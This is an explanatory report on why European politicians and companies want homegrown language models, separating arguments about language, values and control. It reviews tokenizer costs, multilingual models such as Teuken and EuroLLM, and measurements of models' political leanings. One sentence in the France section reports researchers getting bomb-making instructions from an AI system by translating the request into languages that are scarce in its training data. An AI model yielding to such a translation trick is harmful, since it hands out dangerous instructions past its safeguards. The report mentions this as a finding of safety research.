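# European arguments for homegrown language models on grounds of language and culture

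## What European leaders and companies said was at risk

A large language model ("model" for short) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. American companies make many of the best-known ones, including OpenAI's GPT series, which powers the chatbot ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini. Since about 2021, European politicians, companies and research groups have argued that Europe relies too heavily on these products and should have homegrown models, meaning models that a company or public project based in Europe develops. Some fear for Europe's languages, some for its values or its industry, and many speeches mention all three.

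Developers build a model in two stages, and different complaints concern different stages. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model works through a huge body of text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After "the capital of France is", for example, "Paris" should get a high probability. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of phrasing, but only from the text it is given. If very little of that text is in Estonian, the model gets very little practice in Estonian.

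Post-training follows pretraining and uses far less material. People write example answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to match. This shapes how blunt the model is, whether it will joke about religion, how it handles contested political questions, and what it declines to say. A pretrained model already has some leanings from the text it learned from, but a developer's deliberate choices about manners and opinions mostly enter in post-training.

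### Three claims that speakers run together

The language argument is that American models serve European languages badly. UN Geneva's *Mind your language* (2025) reports that in 2022 ChatGPT answered a question at length in English, but gave only two paragraphs and an apology when asked the same question in French. Anyone can check for such differences by asking in both languages, and an American company can fix them. By March 2025, Joseph Nkalwo Ngoula, who advises the UN mission of the International Organisation of La Francophonie on digital policy, thought the message was getting through. "Tech companies are listening," he said after a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

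The values claim is that American models reflect American values in the opinions they express, the subjects they avoid or the history they treat as universal. A model could write excellent French and still answer a question about headscarves in schools the way an American would. This claim is harder to test because somebody has to decide which values are American and which are European, and Europeans disagree with each other about many of them.

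Another concern is control, because whoever owns a model can set terms or cut off access. This could apply even to a model that wrote flawless Finnish and reflected Finnish views. Of the claims, this is the closest to digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to decide which digital systems it uses, and on what terms, without another power's permission. Pablo Chavez, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), gave a stricter definition for AI, under which domestic actors develop, deploy and control a nation's models, infrastructure and data. A ministry that runs an American open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own machines has a fair amount of sovereignty under the first definition but does not meet the second.

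The remedies also differ. Better collections of text would help with language, whoever trains on them. A European firm could partly address the concern about values by post-training an American open-weight model to European taste. Only the argument about control gives a direct reason to care where the developer is based.

### Germany, 2021 to 2023

All three claims were in print before ChatGPT existed. Lorenz Lehmhaus (2021) was head of communications at Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that was then developing its own models. In a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, *In Deutschlands Zukunft vertrauen*, he wrote that a "European" AI must rest on all European languages and on the values of the European Union. He wanted every language covered out of fairness between countries, because only then could each of them, large or small, profit from the technology. He also called Europe's linguistic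 and cultural variety an incomparable competitive advantage. This is a company's view, which treats languages more as a market to serve than as a heritage under threat.

Most of the paper is about dependence, though. Lehmhaus argued that if Germany remained only a customer of American or Chinese innovators, it would hand over data and profits and lose any say in how the technology developed. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to which Microsoft had quickly secured exclusive commercial rights.

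Two years later, Aleph Alpha's evidence to parliament no longer included the language argument. Jonas Andrulis, the company's founder and chief executive, wrote a statement for the Bundestag digital committee's hearing of 24 May 2023. The committee had largely made the control claim itself when it asked how Germany could avoid complete dependence, given that nearly three quarters of large models came from the United States and another fifteen percent from China. Andrulis answered in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis* that working with European suppliers would secure operational independence, put "our values" into practice and keep value creation at home. He mentioned values twice more, both times in passing, and wrote nothing about how well any model handles German.

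He spoke mostly about money and regulation. Aleph Alpha had raised 28 million euros, which he put at three orders of magnitude less than OpenAI. He also made one practical point about control, unrelated to geopolitics. A company that uses a model for something high-risk can hardly answer for it, he argued, if it can't see how the model produces its results or run the system reliably on its own infrastructure.

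German industry's fullest plan dates from the same year. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* is a feasibility study for LEAM (Large European AI Models), a proposed dedicated computing centre where German researchers and companies could train large models. The economics ministry commissioned it from the KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry's association, and several institutes and firms worked on it. Jörg Bienert, the association's president, opened his foreword by writing that people mostly put up with Google's dominance because they trust the company. He then asked readers to imagine Elon Musk taking over its parent company, Alphabet, and asked whether Europe could still make sensible use of the internet without Google's services.

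For Bienert, the decisive question was who owns the technology, the data and the resources. The foreword mentions European values in only one sentence, as a focus of the planned project. A later section of the study covers multilingual European models, and Bienert named OpenGPT-X, a German research project working on such models, as a partner. But the introduction opens with text that ChatGPT wrote, to show how powerful these systems had already become. It presents their writing ability as a strength, if anything, and the concern it raises is who would own them.

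### France, 2024 to 2026

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the Paris company Mistral, made the values claim more plainly than any of the Germans. In a 2024 New York Times interview, republished in India by DT Next as *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US*, he said that models were "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values differ "in subtle but important ways". The article contains no example of such a difference. Mensch also made the control claim, saying "We can't have a strategic dependency" and complaining that without a European champion the United States sets the road map. The only concrete cultural detail comes from the reporter, who wrote that Mistral's training data included reams of out-of-copyright French literature from the nineteenth century, which may not give a chatbot the values of present-day France.

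Language became a leading concern in October 2024, when France hosted the summit of the Francophonie, the organisation of French-speaking states, at Villers-Cotterêts. President Emmanuel Macron called there for "a Francophone approach to artificial intelligence", according to PPP ESCP's *AI and the invisible battle of languages* (2025). On the opening day, a group of scholars published a letter criticising AI's English-centred approach. Euronews (2024), reporting on the letter, also described a safety risk in languages that AI models handle poorly. Researchers had obtained bomb-making instructions from an AI system by using Google Translate to put the request into languages mostly absent from its training data.

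The French culture ministry was more dramatic in its account of the summit. It wrote that AI works on data that is 90% English, more than 80% of it in the service of "Anglo-Saxon" companies, and only a "derisory" 0.2% French. It gave no source for these figures. It called the result a "hegemonic suffocation" and wanted machines able to speak and "think" in French, using content that expresses "our references, our cultures, our choices". The ministry seems to assume that training a model on French text also gives it French values and judgement. That may be partly right, since models do absorb attitudes as well as grammar in pretraining, but the claim needs evidence.

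The summit's own demands were milder and did not require a French owner. In article 20 of their declaration, the member states asked Francophone institutions to work on training generative AI in French, and they appealed separately to the big digital platforms.

Four months later, Macron gave a very different speech to close the first day of the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. He spoke mostly about 109 billion euros of investment, data centres, nuclear electricity, engineers and faster permits. Six sentences, about a twentieth of the speech, were about culture. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) said France would pursue AI in the service of "a model that is ours". By "model" he meant a kind of society, and he listed copyright, human creativity, the protection of children and "the values that are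 ours". He didn't mention what languages AI systems work in, and he delivered most of the speech in English.

He advised Europeans to "buy European", saying that Americans, Chinese and Indians prefer a good product made at home and that Europeans should have the same reflex. This argument also had little to do with culture. He also assured American and Asian suppliers that they were still welcome. In remarks on a French and Indian "third way" in AI, reported by Entrepreneur, he put much more emphasis on control, saying "we want to depend on no one".

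On 20 March 2025, International Francophonie Day, culture minister Rachida Dati returned to Villers-Cotterêts to inaugurate the Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC), a body of EU member states that pools language data and supports European models. In the text that the Ministère de la Culture (2025) published, she called linguistic pluralism a distinctive trait of European identity and said she wanted French to become a reference language for AI development, alongside the languages of France's partners. Her central argument was that Europeans need AI "in keeping with what we are, we Europeans" if they want to be sovereign, and so free in their choices, and that this means moving the technology to France and Europe.

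Neither step follows on its own. A country can fully control a system that has no cultural character, such as its power grid, and a company in Ohio could in principle build a model that suits Europeans very well. Dati needed another reason to think that only Europeans would build such a model, and the closest she came was a warning about excessive dependence on foreign "hegemonies".

The values she listed were mostly legal: respect for copyright, fair payment to creators and protection of users. Copyright took up about a quarter of the speech, more than languages did. These are rules for how a developer behaves, whereas Mensch was talking about what a model writes. Advocates of homegrown models also disagree about the rules. Dati wanted developers to summarise their training data in enough detail for rights-holders to enforce their rights. Andrulis had listed a very similar requirement, from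 the draft of the EU's AI Act, among those he thought a small company would struggle to meet.

By February 2026 Macron was mostly talking about independence. Business Today's *'We don't want to be dependent on US or Chinese model'* (2026) reported that on the 18th he told students at AIIMS, a medical institute in New Delhi, that India, France and Europe did not want to be "dependent on a totally US or totally Chinese model". At the AI Impact Summit in the same city the next day, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he credited India with choosing small, task-specific models and said that "Europe chose sovereign and scaled", with Mistral as his example. He added that no country was bound to be only a market where foreign companies sell models and collect citizens' data. He remained open to American models, on terms of "mutual respect and independence".

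Macron spent about fifty of the speech's roughly 2,100 words on language, and he was talking about Indian languages. He announced a translation tool and remarked that "AI that doesn't understand dialects is not AI for all". He said France and India shared the values he invoked, including science and the rule of law. The speech offers little basis for arguing that a specifically European culture needs its own model.

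Macron makes the language claim most sharply in an undated video clip, Grabien's *Macron*. He says the "big risk" is a global AI whose models and apps are "100 percent trained on English models", in a field dominated by "the Anglo-Saxons" and the Chinese. He argues that protecting the diversity of languages would avoid biases and improve quality, joining the values claim and the language claim in one sentence. He is speaking to Indians, since he compares their 22 official languages with France's attachment to the Francophonie. News On AIR (2026) reported a half-hour conversation on AI with Macron at AIIMS on 18 February, and New Kerala's *India & France Launch AI Health Center at AIIMS Delhi with Macron* (2026) also mentions linguistic and cultural diversity. The clip may come from that day, but this is a guess. The danger he describes is also hypothetical, since even the culture ministry's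 figure for English was 90%.

He returned to the subject in June 2026, saying that France and India believed in "a true partnership in multilingualism" and in open models, according to Asianet Newsable's *India, France champion reliable, open and ethical AI* (2026).

### Who relies on which claim

Concern about control appears in almost every source. Language is an important argument mainly in Lehmhaus's paper, at the two Villers-Cotterêts events and in Macron's clip. Andrulis, Bienert and, in Paris, Macron also wanted to keep money, jobs and know-how in Europe, a motive separate from the three claims.

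| Speaker and occasion | Language | Values | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmhaus, 2021 | Yes, all European languages | Yes, EU values | Main argument |
| Bienert, LEAM foreword, 2023 | No | One sentence | Main argument |
| Andrulis, May 2023 | No | In passing | Main argument, with funding |
| Mensch, 2024 | No | Yes, without an example | Yes |
| Culture ministry on the Francophonie summit, October 2024 | Main argument | Yes, merged with language | Minor |
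| Macron, Paris, February 2025 | No | Six sentences | Minor; mostly an economic case |
| Dati, March 2025 | Yes | Yes, mainly copyright | Yes |
| Macron, New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Briefly, on Indian languages | Values shared with India | Main argument |
| Macron, undated clip | Main argument | Yes, as "biases" | Minor |

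## The language argument and the multilingual models built on it

Training a model mostly on English leaves it with too little text in other languages to learn from. It can also produce a tokenizer that splits words in those languages into more pieces, which makes them slower and more expensive to process.

### Less text, in smaller pieces

The shortage of text is extreme for the smallest languages. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) found about 35 trillion words of English in two large public collections of web text, but under 30 billion each of Estonian and Latvian, and under 2 billion each of Irish and Maltese. Training a model on the web as it stands would mean using at least 17,000 words of English for every word of Maltese.

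The developer builds the tokenizer before pretraining. In the most common method, a program starts from single characters or bytes and finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text. It makes that pair a new token and repeats the step until the vocabulary is full, usually at between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while Finnish or Greek words stay in fragments. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.3 cuts the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four pieces, and that of the Chinese model Qwen3 cuts it into nine.

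Researchers call the average number of tokens per word "fertility". Ovcharov ran six tokenizers over the same sentences in 25 languages and found average fertilities of 1.23 for English, 1.52 for French, 1.76 for German, 2.25 for Polish, 2.99 for Finnish and 3.10 for Maltese. At these rates, a model that can handle 4,096 tokens at once has room for about 3,330 words of English, 2,330 of German or 1,370 of Finnish. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token, so a Finnish word costs about 2.4 times as much as an English one.

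Training also takes more computation. In *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023) from the German OpenGPT-X project built 24 tokenizers, half from English text alone and half from a mixture of English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. They trained a small model with each one and kept everything else the same. The computation per word is the computation per token times the number of tokens per word. For German, the English-only tokenizer that required the most computation took 4.88 billion operations per word, 68% more than the 2.91 billion for the multilingual tokenizer that required the least.

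The effect on quality was less consistent. On one test, sorting German news articles by topic, accuracy ranged from 15% to 43% depending on the tokenizer, but averages across all the multilingual tests differed by only about two points. Ali and colleagues concluded that a low token count may be necessary for good results but doesn't guarantee them. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that languages with little training text were the most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer, yet giving them a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer made the model's predictions in those languages worse.

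Per-word figures also exaggerate what users pay. One Finnish word can replace several English ones, as *talossani* does for "in my house". When Hakimov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play the same set of games in 30 languages, the run cost $24.70 in English, $29.40 in German and $30.20 in Finnish. Finnish therefore cost 22% more than English, far less than the per-word ratio of 2.4 would suggest. Irish and Lithuanian cost more than twice as much as English, but neither has more tokens per word than Finnish, so something else must have raised the cost, perhaps longer games.

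European developers don't always build tokenizers that suit European languages. Occiglot's *eu tokenizer perfomance* compared several early tokenizers and found that the French company Mistral's used 1.70 tokens per French word, against 1.59 for Meta's Llama and 1.48 for Google's Gemma. In Greek, Mistral's used 5.80 and Gemma's 2.63. Tokenizers now handle the big western languages efficiently. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) puts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss at 1.3 tokens per word for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German.

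### OpenGPT-X and Teuken-7B

OpenGPT-X aimed to fix both problems. It ran from the start of 2022 to March 2025, and the German economics ministry contributed about €14 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source*. Two Fraunhofer institutes led the consortium. The Jülich research centre supplied the supercomputer, and the other partners included TU Dresden, the AI research centre DFKI, Aleph Alpha, the cloud company IONOS and the broadcaster WDR. In November 2024 the consortium released Teuken-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages.

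About half of Teuken's pretraining text was in languages other than English, about 40% was English, and the rest was computer code. Fraunhofer IAIS contrasts this with 8% non-English data for Llama 3.1. The gap was smaller than these percentages suggest because Meta used more data. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens, while the consortium used about 4 trillion for its first release, according to *Progress Report* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024). Llama therefore had roughly 1.2 trillion non-English tokens and Teuken roughly 2 trillion. Meta's share presumably included non-European languages as well, but the larger difference was in English, where Llama had many times more tokens.

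Teuken's new tokenizer worked well. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Teuken Model Card and multilingual benchmarks* compares the processing each language needs with what English needs under Llama 3. German needed 22% more with Teuken's tokenizer. With Mistral 7B's tokenizer, Hungarian needed 148% more and Greek 449% more.

To compare the models themselves, the researchers machine-translated four well-known English tests into other European languages. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, and in HellaSwag the model must pick the sensible continuation of a passage. TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common falsehoods. MMLU covers more than fifty school and university subjects. The table gives the percentages of correct answers from Ali and colleagues' later results, for a version of Teuken pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. The six large languages are English, German, French, Italian,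 Spanish and Portuguese.

| Model | All four tests, 21 languages | Six large languages | Fifteen others | MMLU only, 21 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | 57.0 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 56.3 | 62.3 | 53.8 | 57.6 |
| Salamandra 7B (Spain) | 54.3 | 56.5 | 53.5 | 45.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 61.3 | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Pharia-1 7B (Aleph Alpha) | 41.7 | 58.0 | 35.2 | 36.6 |

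Teuken leads Llama by 0.7 points overall, whereas an earlier version trailed by 2.6. Teuken did better in the fifteen less widely spoken languages, as its designers had hoped, and worse in the large ones. In German the two were nearly level, at 58.8 for Teuken and 59.1 for Llama. Teuken's main weakness was knowledge. It scored twelve points below Llama on MMLU, a test left out of the bar chart in the press release announcing the model. This gap may be because Teuken was trained on much less English and so missed facts that Llama could carry over into other languages, though Llama also had more training overall.

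A model developed in Europe does not necessarily perform well in European languages. Aleph Alpha was a partner in OpenGPT-X, yet its own model, Pharia, scored far worse than Llama in the fifteen smaller languages. The mix of training text seems to have mattered much more than where the developer was based.

The tests are translated from English, so a model can lose points because of a clumsy translation, and the questions keep their English-speaking setting. The researchers also left out Irish, Maltese and Croatian because machine translation into them wasn't good enough. The language argument ought to be strongest for Irish and Maltese, but these tests can't show whether Teuken helps with either.

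OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken 7B-base-v0.6* restricts that version to private, non-commercial, research and educational use and says it isn't intended for maths or coding. The project released an earlier version under a licence that allows commercial use. The card also says that the model is meant to reflect European values, which these tests don't measure.

### EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM and a German change of course

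*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a larger multilingual model, built by a group centred on the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon with partners in Paris, Edinburgh and elsewhere. The model has about 22 billion parameters and covers the 24 EU languages and eleven more, including Catalan, Galician, Norwegian, Ukrainian, Arabic and Chinese. The team pretrained it on about 4 trillion tokens and calls its results competitive with those of similarly sized models. The team had already released two smaller models, and with this one it also published its multilingual web text, post-training examples and code.

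Despite the model's European name, 60% of its post-training examples are in English and 20% are in all other languages combined. The team also had open models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama write many of the answers, and used a scoring model derived from Google's Gemma to choose the best. A homegrown model can therefore pick up much of its style from Chinese and American models.

OpenEuroLLM has the most official backing of these projects. It brings together 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres under the Czech computational linguist Jan Hajič and Peter Sarlin of Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chip company AMD. heise online's *Language model* reported early in 2025 that the partners planned a family of models in 35 languages, including those of EU members and candidate countries, and promised to make both the training data and the weights open.

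Reports of the project's budget disagree. The safer figure for the project itself is €37.4 million, which heise online attributes to the European Commission and which includes €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe programme. Some accounts give €52 million instead. That number may come from an earlier plan, since the tender documents mentioned €54 million over several years, or it may include costs outside the agreed budget, but this is a guess.

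ALT-EDIC is one of OpenEuroLLM's partners. Dati put the funding for four ALT-EDIC projects at €88.3 million, but adding that to OpenEuroLLM's budget could count some money twice. By mid-2026, OpenEuroLLM's home page presented its goals, partners, a winter school and conference appearances but listed no released models, though its partners may have published some elsewhere.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) presents Soofi S, which covers two languages instead of 24. Germany's economics ministry funded this model too. The KI Bundesverband coordinated the work, Bienert advised, and several of the Teuken researchers took part. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues argue that multilingual models "spread their capacity thinly across dozens of languages" and so give German less than its economic and scientific weight deserves.

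They trained it on about 27 trillion tokens, several times as many as Teuken or EuroLLM, and raised German to 15.3% of the higher-quality text for the later part of pretraining. Droste and colleagues report that it beats every other fully open model they tested in both languages and roughly matches open-weight models of 14 to 27 billion parameters. This looks like a success for German, but it is also a retreat from Lehmhaus's 2021 idea that a European model must serve every European language.

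### How well models handled European languages in 2026

Hakimov and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in August 2026. They had nine models play 14 dialogue games in all 24 EU languages and six others. In one game, a model describes a word without using forbidden words, and another copy of the model tries to guess it. In others, the players negotiate over objects or find their way around a map. A program checks whether they follow the rules and reach the goal. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games a model finishes without breaking the rules multiplied by the quality of its play in those games.

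| Model | Type | English | French | German | Estonian | Irish | Maltese | Average, 30 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | American, closed | 91.8 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | American, closed | 84.4 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Chinese, open-weight | 65.6 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese, open-weight | 64.8 | 52.4 | 70.1 | 58.1 | 37.8 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
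| Nemotron 3 Ultra | American, open-weight | 68.2 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | American, open-weight | 50.6 | 52.9 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 34.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Chinese, open-weight | 55.6 | 53.9 | 42.5 | 46.8 | 32.4 | 40.1 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | French, open-weight | 54.6 | 45.8 | 49.4 | 31.5 | 19.3 | 12.3 | 40.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Swiss, open-weight | 21.4 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 16.0 |

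These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that American models serve European languages badly. GPT-5.4 scored as well in Estonian and Maltese as in English, and its lowest score in an EU language was 74.1, in Romanian. Both closed American models beat every open-weight model in every official EU language. Mistral's 675-billion-parameter flagship scored lower in French than all seven American and Chinese models.

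The complaint does hold for open-weight models, including the American ones. Among the EU languages, all seven were weakest in either Irish or Maltese, and their scores rose with the amount of web text in a language, while those of the closed models did not. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that good performance in small languages needs resources beyond public web collections. That seems likely, but a larger or better-trained model might also transfer more of what it learned in English. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to disclose more about their training for anyone to tell.

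Individual scores warrant caution. The researchers ran each language only once. GPT-5.2 translated the games and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the translations, so the wording may suit later models from the same two companies. Native speakers checked only six languages, which did not include Irish or Maltese. The games also reward following instructions and reaching a goal, so a model could win them while writing clumsy Maltese. Still, the gap between 92 and 12 is probably too large for these problems to explain.

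The evaluation omits Teuken, EuroLLM and Salamandra because testing a model in 30 languages took two to four days and the budget ran out. Hakimov and colleagues say these would be the most useful models to add. Apertus, a small Swiss model, is a poor substitute for them, and Mistral sells a general product that wasn't designed around the EU's 24 official languages. The results therefore show that Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, is behind, but not how well a publicly funded multilingual model would do.

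### Adapting someone else's model

The main objection to the language argument for homegrown models is that there are cheaper ways to get a model that writes good Finnish. One is to help an American company improve its model in the language. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it was working with Iceland's government and the Reykjavik language company Miðeind, and volunteers there rated GPT-4's Icelandic answers so that OpenAI could train on the ratings. Iceland has fewer than half a million people and would struggle to pay for a frontier model of its own.

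Another way is to download an open-weight model and continue its pretraining on text in the target language. Occiglot, a European research project, does this. It first measures how many tokens the existing tokenizer uses per word, and adds new tokens to the vocabulary only if the figure is above 2.0. By that rule, the Romance languages, Dutch and German could keep Mistral's tokenizer, while the other language groups needed additions.

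One of its models started from Mistral 7B and was trained on another 293 billion tokens of multilingual text and code, about a fourteenth of what the first Teuken release used. The model's results in Ali and colleagues' tests were mixed. Across the six large languages, it scored 71.2 on HellaSwag, ahead of 67.0 for a later release of Mistral 7B, but trailed it on MMLU, 51.8 to 56.0. In the fifteen other languages, it averaged 43.2 against Mistral's 49.2. Adaptation improved sentence completion with relatively little training data, but may have cause the model to lose some of its other knowledge. Mistral is French, but the steps would be the same with Llama or Qwen.

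Soofi S is a compromise between adapting an existing model and building a new one. Its makers used the published design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged but trained the model from scratch on their own mixture of text. They therefore did not have to design an architecture, and existing software could run the model from the first day.

Supporters of homegrown models can fairly reply that someone who adapts an open-weight model usually can't see what text its developer used. The EuroLLM team published its web collection, so an Irish linguist can check how much Irish is in it and how good it is. Their argument about control is also sound for closed models. If OpenAI has the best Icelandic model, it can raise the price or withdraw it, and the Icelandic volunteers have no copy. That worry applies much less to an open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded, although the ministry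 has no guarantee that the next version will be open too.

Recent results weaken the reply that public projects must serve neglected languages such as Maltese because companies see too little money in them to invest. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese, whatever OpenAI's motives were. The public projects have also found small languages difficult. Teuken's developers couldn't test Irish or Maltese, and Soofi's developers dropped every language except German and English.

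Training a new model in Europe doesn't create more Irish text. Hakimov and colleagues suggest public broadcast archives as a source, and ALT-EDIC exists to do work such as pooling this material. Decades of Irish-language radio transcripts would improve American models as much as European ones, unless the broadcaster restricted who could train on them.

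## The values argument and what measurements show

A model can pick up values from its pretraining text, from the people whose answers and preferences guide post-training, and from rules the developer writes. A European developer could choose all three differently from an American one, but European projects have borrowed a good deal from abroad, especially in post-training, where much of a model's attitude seems to form.

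### Text, people and rules

Advocates of multilingual models often expect models to absorb values from the text they are trained on. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested a narrow version of this idea by examining where a model's favouritism between countries comes from. They compared seven families of small open-weight models from American, French and Chinese developers before and after post-training. They gave the models short scenarios, such as one country shooting down a military plane in its airspace, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the order of the countries and asked which side had acted less justifiably, so that a tendency to pick the first answer would cancel out.

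Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China after pretraining, although Bladon and Bent say most of its training text was Chinese. After post-training, it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training shifted the model's leaning on China in the direction expected from the developer's nationality. Coin flips would give a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Pretrained models may also have leanings that a choice between two letters doesn't reveal.

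The one European model, Mistral 7B, leaned towards France when the scenarios were in French and against it when they were in English. This is weak evidence that the model reflects a French company's loyalties, because Google's Gemma scored slightly higher for France under French prompts, and in English Mistral gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, cite a suggestion that chatbots lean left partly because writing and rating answers in post-training attracts young, well-educated liberals. A European developer could recruit a more representative group, but hiring the same sort of people in Europe might not change much. Some projects, including EuroLLM, use models instead of people for much of this work. The Swiss Apertus team rated answers on uncontroversial topics with a ready-made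 scoring model built on Meta's Llama.

*Apertus* (2025) describes the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles that the Swiss team wrote for handling controversial topics. They draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97.3% of those who took a side agreed with each article. This doesn't show that the charter is particularly Swiss, because hardly anyone objects to accuracy or preventing harm. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning as the most important principle, and collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognisably Swiss article, among the less important ones.

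The team then had Qwen3, a Chinese model from Alibaba, interpret the Swiss charter and score possible answers against it from 1 to 9, and trained Apertus on the results.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, give more reason to doubt that the charter is distinctive. They first trained the new version on general qualities such as helpfulness, which alone raised its adherence to the charter by more than 20 points. When they later tried the dedicated charter stage on the larger of their two models, it added only 2.4%. Most of the charter's requirements seem to be things any developer would want from a chatbot.

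The charter stage also took little computing power, two hours on 128 processors for the smaller model, whereas pretraining the original Apertus took 15 trillion tokens of text. Adding European rules to an American open-weight model would therefore take a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to build one.

American companies write such rules too. Valette's *Culture et acculturation des grands modèles de langue* describes an early "constitution" for Anthropic's Claude that drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its first principle was to prefer answers that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", wording very close to the French national motto.

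### Teuken and the 24 languages

OpenGPT-X made the most explicit claim that a multilingual model has European values. Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X* page cites Teuken's multilingual training and its similar results across languages, and concludes, "Consequently, it reflects European characteristics, norms, and values." OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4* says that Teuken reflects European values better than English-centric models do.

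Neither page cites a test of values. The model card reports the four translated tests already described and mentions others of arithmetic and translation. Similar scores across languages do not show whose opinions the model expresses, because a model with American opinions could express them equally well in all 24 languages.

The post-training data make the inference even weaker. Of about 210,000 examples, three quarters are in English or German, and the project's researchers machine-translated most of the German ones from English. Most other languages have only two or three thousand examples each, and the card's table has none for Croatian or Latvian. More than a third of all the examples come from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. If post-training is the main influence on a model's conversational habits and opinions, many of Teuken's came from ChatGPT.

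Weeber and colleagues tested whether a model's political answers change with the language of the question, which is close to the missing step in the argument. They asked 15 models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Among the six models with the most stable answers, overall left-right position did not differ significantly between languages. The main exception was the environment, where answers in German, Spanish and Italian were greener than those in English. The researchers then trained two models on English party manifestos to shift their answers left or right, and the answers moved by almost the same amount in all five languages.

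Adding French text to a model's training data probably doesn't give it a separate set of French opinions. The measurements mostly covered small models and widely spoken western languages, so results might differ for Estonian or Maltese.

The best evidence in Teuken's favour comes from outside the project. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation, and asked how favourable the writer seemed towards the person described. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, since people ask chatbots who somebody is more often than they ask them to rate their agreement with a statement.

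Buyl and colleagues then worked out how favourably each model treated figures with particular views, such as support for the EU, and placed the models on a map whose main axis runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Teuken's answers in French and Spanish were clear outliers at the progressive end, which suggests that both the model and the language of the question mattered. But they didn't place European citizens on the same map, so their results don't show whether Teuken was closer to those citizens than Mistral or GPT-4o was.

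The same study makes it harder to treat "American values" as one thing, because Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the range of American models. Gemini was much more favourable to figures associated with minority rights and the environment. Buyl and colleagues grouped American and European models as "Western" for most of their regional comparisons, so they didn't test the difference that Mensch described.

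### American models and European opinion

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), later extended to newer models, compared five GPT models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The comparison used ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to Sweden, Norway and Denmark. The United States was not among the three closest countries for any of the four most recent of the five models.

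That result counts against the claim that these models have American values, at least on the subjects the survey covers, but it doesn't show that they have European values. The countries furthest from GPT-4 in values were Jordan, Moldova and Tunisia, and Moldova is in Europe.

Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country doesn't reliably bring its answers closer to opinion there. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone from Jordan, its distance from Jordanian opinion fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but when they told it to answer as a Finn, its distance from Finnish opinion rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

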